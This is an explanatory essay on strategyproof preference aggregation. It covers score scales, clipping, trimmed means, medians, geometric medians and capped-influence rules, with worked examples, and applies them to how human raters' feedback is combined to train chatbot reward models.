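Intensity can matter even if only one person's preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only choices between answers can always find the chatbot a person likes best among those the engineers can build. The engineers can't learn from choices alone, for instance, that the person values correcting one piece of dangerous medical advice more than polishing the style of two other answers. They may need to know this because improving one answer can make another worse. If they could choose each answer independently, they could make all three improvements and would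 only need to know which answer the person prefers for each question.

### When people use the scale differently

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that a reviewer's scores can carry information beyond their order, even if each reviewer's scale is stretched or shifted in any way. They assume only that a reviewer gives better work a higher score. Many researchers defend ranks by arguing the opposite, that people use rating scales so differently that only the order of each person's scores means anything.

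In the simplest case, two reviewers each score a different paper, assigned at random. Ranks are useless because each reviewer has seen only one paper. Suppose paper A is better. Nadia, who is generous, would give A a 9 and B a 7, while Omar would give A a 4 and B a 3. The paper with the higher score is always the one Nadia reviewed, so picking it is right half the time.

But the gap between the scores contains a clue. If Nadia gets the better paper, the gap is 9 − 3 = 6, and if she gets the worse one, it is 7 − 4 = 3. The gap in favour of the generous reviewer's paper is always larger when that paper is the better one. Wang and Shah therefore pick the higher-scoring paper with a probability that rises with the gap g, such as

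½(1 + g/(1 + g)).

This picks A 92.9 per cent of the time when Nadia has A and 12.5 per cent of the time when Omar has it, so on average it is right 52.7 per cent of the time. Wang and Shah prove that such a rule always beats a coin toss, and that no rule without randomness can guarantee this. With many reviewers per paper, comparing the papers' mean or median scores doesn't guarantee it either.

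The advantage is small. In Wang and Shah's simulation with one biased reviewer, the best version of the rule made about 9 per cent fewer errors than a coin toss. They also limit their claim to careful work such as peer review. In quick online tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and ranking is often easier and faster.

A greater difficulty for contested decisions is Wang and Shah's assumption that reviewers don't misreport scores to influence the result. Suppose Omar reviews A and wants it to win. If he raises his score from 4 to 10, A's chance of winning against Nadia's 7 rises from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent. The rule can't use the gap between scores without letting larger gaps change the result, and that gives people with a stake a reason to exaggerate.

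Scores are therefore more useful when raters have no stake in the result, as when they stand in for a developer. Whitfill and Slocum collected their amounts for that purpose, and chatbots trained on them did better on tests such as Arena-Hard than chatbots trained on plain choices. Their raters said naming an amount took only about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing an answer.

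## Clipping, trimming and the median

Engineers who want to keep the distances between scores can weaken only the extreme ones. Clipping replaces any report beyond a limit with the limit itself. Trimming discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports before averaging. Both keep a single extreme report from moving the average far, but people still gain by exaggerating. Using the median removes that gain on a single scale, but the method is hard to extend to a chatbot with many features.

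### Clipping shortens the scale

Suppose the office manager announces that he will treat any request below 20 degrees as 20 and any request above 25 as 25. Marta, who wants 24, still gains by asking for 25 or more, because the manager is still taking the mean, only on a scale from 20 to 25. In equilibrium, Piotr and Ines count as 20, Marta and Sam count as 25, and Jonas, who wants 22, gets it by asking for 20. The thermostat is set to 22, as it was without clipping, although the requests look more reasonable.

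In a large group with limits a and b, the share of people who want more than the outcome y is 1 − F(y). They all count as b and everyone else counts as a, so

y = a + (b − a)(1 − F(y)).

In the vote on cycle lanes, where F(y) = √y, exaggeration raised the average from an honest 0.33 to 0.38. Clipping reports to between 0.25 and 0.75 changes the equation to y = 0.75 − 0.5√y and moves the outcome further from the honest average, to 0.42. Clipping raises every 0 to 0.25 and lowers every 1 to 0.75, and the average goes up because most voters in this town were reporting 0. Clipping would have raised the average to 0.40 even if everyone had been honest.

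More people can now write what they think without hurting their own interests. A voter who wants 0.1 can report 0.1, because the rule counts it as 0.25, just as it would count a 0. In this town, 63 per cent of the voters have peaks outside the limits and lose nothing by being honest. But their honesty doesn't improve the outcome, because the rule ignores how far beyond the limit a report lies.

Narrower limits leave less room to exaggerate, but they also rule out more outcomes. Limits of 0 and 0.79 would bring the average to exactly 0.33 here. But to find those limits, the organisers would need to know how the town's true opinions are distributed, and they could then calculate the honest average without a vote.

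### Trimming stops only a lone exaggerator

Suppose the manager instead drops the highest and lowest requests and averages the other three. With honest requests, the thermostat goes to 21.7 degrees. The manager drops Marta's 24 because it is the highest, so asking for 30 wouldn't change the temperature.

But Sam, who wants 23, can ask for 30. The manager now drops his request and counts Marta's 24 instead, so the thermostat rises to 22. If Marta then asks for 30 as well, the manager can drop only one of the two exaggerated requests, and the thermostat rises to 24, exactly what she wants.

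Louis and colleagues prove that trimming almost never makes people moderate. They look for a strong equilibrium, a set of reports that no group of people can change together in a way that benefits every member. An ordinary equilibrium only requires that nobody can gain by changing their report alone, and under trimming, any number that everyone requests meets that requirement, even if they all dislike it. For example, if all five people ask for 15 degrees, nobody can change the result alone, because the manager would drop any different request. But if all five are cold at 15 degrees, they would benefit from raising their requests together, so this isn't a strong equilibrium.

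Many games have no strong equilibrium, but the theorem says that a trimmed mean always has one, and that all its strong equilibria lead to the same outcome. Unless the rule discards everything except the middle report, people whose peak is above the outcome report 1 and people whose peak is below it report 0. If j of n people report 1 and the rule drops d reports from each end, then j − d of the remaining n − 2d reports are 1s, and the outcome is

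(j − d) / (n − 2d),

or the nearest end of the scale. These fractions replace the evenly spaced phantom voters of the mean rule. The outcome is again the median of the phantoms and the peaks.

Louis and colleagues work through a group with peaks at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85.

| Rule | Outcome if honest | Phantoms | Reports in strong equilibrium | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 |
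| Drop one at each end | 0.35 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.25, 1, 1 | 0.25 |

Trimming doesn't change anyone's report here until only the middle one is left. Removing one report from each end does lower the average, from 2/5 (three 0s and two 1s) to 1/3 (two 0s and a 1). Under the median, the other four people could also report their peaks without affecting the result.

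More trimming pushes the phantoms towards the ends of the scale, where they have less effect. The strategic outcome therefore moves away from the centre and towards the median peak, or stays the same, whatever the peaks are. The experiment in Cyprus found the same movement, although votes became clearly more honest only under the median. When reports are honest, more trimming can move the outcome away from the median peak as well as towards it. With peaks at 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1, the honest outcome goes from 0.33 to 0.22 to 0.30 as trimming increases, while the strategic outcome goes from 0.36 to 0.33 to 0.30.

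The same count works for a large group. If the rule drops a share t of the reports at each end, the outcome y satisfies y = (1 − F(y) − t)/(1 − 2t). In the cycle-lane vote this gives the following results.

| Share dropped at each end | Everyone honest | Everyone exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| All but the middle report | 0.25 | 0.25 |

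Dropping the highest and lowest quarters, as the administrators of the benchmark interest rate LIBOR did, happens to bring the outcome close to 0.33, the average of the town's honest votes. Exaggeration raises the outcome in this vote and trimming lowers it, so the two errors nearly cancel, but in other votes they can add up.

Trimming also removes the protection for minorities that made Renault and Trannoy favour the mean. If 10 per cent of a town want 1 and the rest want 0, the mean is 0.1. If the organisers drop the highest and lowest tenth of the ballots, they discard all the minority's ballots and the outcome is 0.

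### Why the median is strategyproof on one scale

Wojtowicz and colleagues, building on work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, describe strategyproof methods in terms of menus. A person's menu is the set of outcomes they can bring about, given what everyone else reports. A method is strategyproof exactly when it always gives an honest person their favourite outcome from their menu.

Marta wants the temperature to be 24 degrees, and her colleagues honestly ask for 19, 20, 22 and 23. Under the median rule, she can bring about any temperature between the two middle requests, 20 and 22. If she honestly asks for 24, she gets 22, the closest she can get to what she wants. Under the mean rule, she can bring about any temperature from 19.8 to 22.8, but an honest request gets her only 21.6. To get 22.8, she has to lie and ask for 30.

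When a group has an even number of members, the median is usually taken as the midpoint of the two middle reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) points out that this lets members gain by exaggerating again. If four people want 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the midpoint is 0.5, and the person who wants 0.4 can get it by reporting 0.2. Adding one fixed ballot, such as 0.5, solves this because the median is then a single middle number.

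*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures the median's accuracy by the total squared distance between the outcome and people's true peaks. The average of honest reports makes this total as small as possible, and the median gives at most twice that minimum. When the outcome is a single number, the proof reduces to three steps.

1. The distance between the median and the honest average is at most the average distance between the median and people's peaks.
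2. No point has a smaller average distance to the peaks than the median, so this is at most the average distance between the honest average and the peaks.
3. That in turn is at most the standard deviation of the peaks. The average squared distance from the median is the variance plus the squared gap between median and mean, so it is at most twice the variance.

The median is never more than one standard deviation from the average of people's true preferences, so its mean squared distance from those preferences is at most double that of the average. The worst case is a town where slightly more than half want 0 and the rest want 1. No strategyproof rule without randomness can guarantee less than this doubling.

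A random draw can do better. Suppose the manager tosses a coin. On heads he averages the requests, and on tails he sets the thermostat to one request picked at random. If Marta asks for 30 instead of 24, the office is 1.2 degrees warmer on heads, which she likes. On tails, she has a one in five chance of an office that is 6 degrees too warm, which is an expected loss of 1.2 degrees. The gain and the loss cancel in an office of any size n, because her share of the average and her chance of being picked are both 1/n. Huang and colleagues show that draws of this kind make honesty a best response when people care about their expected distance from the outcome. The expected squared distance is then at most 1.5 times the minimum. But if a person's loss grows with the square of the distance, a small lie helps that person again, and no strategyproof lottery can guarantee less than twice the minimum.

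Huang and colleagues mainly study fitting formulas, where each person reports one number and wants the formula's prediction for them to be accurate. They mention the clothing company Zara, where store managers inflated their shipment requests when popular items were scarce. The usual least-squares fit is a form of averaging and rewards this exaggeration. Their alternative minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors, with more weight on the people whose predictions the formula can change most easily. It is strategyproof and, for a formula with c coefficients, at most c + 1 times as inaccurate as least squares on honest data. Raters don't quite fit this model, because a person who scores an answer usually cares about which answers the chatbot gives, and much less about whether the program predicts their own score.

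### Several questions at once

If the office votes on both temperature and brightness, the manager can take a separate median for each. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recount that this rule is strategyproof for individuals. They also cite Kim and Roush, who showed in 1984 that with two questions, any such strategyproof rule must be similar to this one if it treats everyone alike and responds smoothly to reports.

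Separate medians can leave a budget unspent, and they can reward people for lying together. Suppose three people are dividing money among three projects, and each wants all of it for a different one. Every project has a median of zero, so none gets any money. If all three instead proposed an equal split, the outcome would be at a distance of 0.82 from what each of them wants, rather than 1.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone's proposals. Here it gives each project a third, which avoids the empty budget. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as a tug-of-war in which each person pulls the outcome towards their report with the same force, however far away the report is. A minority therefore cannot drag the result as far as it likes.

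People can still choose the direction in which they pull. On a single scale there are only two directions and the honest one is best, but on two questions a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting the direction he wants. Suppose Sam's colleagues are sharply divided about temperature and mostly agree about brightness. The two sides on temperature nearly balance, so one more pull shifts the outcome more easily there than on brightness. Say a pull on temperature has four times the effect of an equal pull on brightness, and Sam wants large and equal increases in both. An honest vote pulls equally on both. If he instead reports a point four times as far away on temperature as on brightness, he moves the outcome about 17 per cent further in the direction he wants.

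El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that there is no general limit on how many times closer misreporting can bring the outcome to a person's peak, but very large gains require very particular peaks. In a large group whose opinions are independent draws from a smooth distribution, there is a limit, which depends on how unevenly the outcome responds to pulls in different directions. If it responds equally in all directions, the gain from lying disappears. If it responds four times as much in one direction as in another, the limit is somewhere between 1.25 and 4 times closer.

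El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn of a vicious circle. Once people tilt their reports towards the most divisive question, the reports are more divided on it than people's real opinions are, which gives everyone a stronger reason to tilt. The group could end up ignoring every other question. A modified median that weakens pulls in the divisive directions can restore honesty in large groups, but the researchers leave open how to find the right correction.

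### Capping influence

Allouah and colleagues, who designed the Mehestan algorithm for putting raters on a common scale, wanted a different guarantee, that no rater can change any answer's score by more than a chosen amount L. An ordinary median fails this test when few people rate an answer, since a single rater then sets its score alone. Allouah and colleagues instead choose the score z that minimises

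z²/(2L) + the sum of the distances from z to the raters' scores.

The first term pulls the score, z, towards zero. At the solution, z equals L times the difference between the number of raters above it and the number below, unless z coincides with a rater's score. With L = 0.1, one rater who gives an answer 10 points moves z from 0 to 0.1, and three such raters move it to 0.3. An honest rater who is the only one to have seen an excellent answer has just as little effect.

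For a single score, this rule also removes the incentive to exaggerate, although Allouah and colleagues don't discuss that. As with the median, a rater's effect on the result depends only on whether their score is above or below it.

Their other rule clips every score to a window around the regularised median and averages the clipped scores. This caps each rater's influence but leaves an incentive to exaggerate, because a more extreme report can still move the result further. The window widens as more people rate the answer. If all scores lie between −1 and 1 and L is 0.1, then with 80 raters the window covers every score, and the rule is the same as the mean. No rater can move the result by more than 0.1, but a rater who wants it higher still gains by reporting 1.

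### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when k raters train a chatbot with many possible answers, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction.

Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99, and value the rest at almost nothing. The shared second choice gives a total of 9.9. But by Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance has to let one rater decide, and that rater's favourite gives a total of only about 1. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that only chooses between two fixed answers, but both answers could be worthless to everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to methods that use chance.

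The bound assumes that raters could rank the possible answers in any order. To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues design an algorithm for a narrower problem, in which each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features and engineers can set the chatbot's average level of each feature independently, within limits.

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's choices.
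2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the rater's choices make plausible.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights, and do this for every plausible combination.
4. Train the chatbot that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

When the raters' weights were averaged, Nadia's false claim to care only about rhyme ruined the chatbot for a hundred raters who wanted accuracy. The same claim has no effect on the median weight, which stays at 1 for accuracy and 0 for rhyme.

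The algorithm would be strategyproof if engineers knew each rater's reported weights exactly. Because they only estimate the weights, an error can occasionally turn a positive median into a negative one, and a rater may gain slightly by answering with such errors in mind. The upper bound on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound also depends on how well the rater's questions cover everything the chatbot might do.

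The result requires the features to be independent. They are not independent if, for example, a chatbot can be detailed or funny but not both, and engineers choose whichever has the higher median weight.

| | Detail | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1 | 0.8 |
| Omar | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Ines | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Median | 1 | 1.1 |

The chatbot is funny, although Nadia and Ines both prefer detail. If Nadia claims a weight of 1.5 for detail, the median weight for detail rises to 1.5 and she gets the detailed chatbot. When features compete, the size of a weight matters again, so people can gain by exaggerating it.

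Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the result falls short of the best total satisfaction. With k raters, f features and m comparisons per rater, the shortfall per rater is at most about √(f/k) + k√(f/m), ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, engineers need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

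The first term relies on the median of the raters' weights settling close to their average as the group grows. That happens when opinions are spread symmetrically, but not when they are skewed. Suppose 60 per cent of raters slightly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 per cent love them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so a chatbot that jokes would give the highest total satisfaction. But the median is −0.1, so the algorithm trains a chatbot that never jokes. Adding raters doesn't help, because the median of a larger group with the same split is still −0.1.
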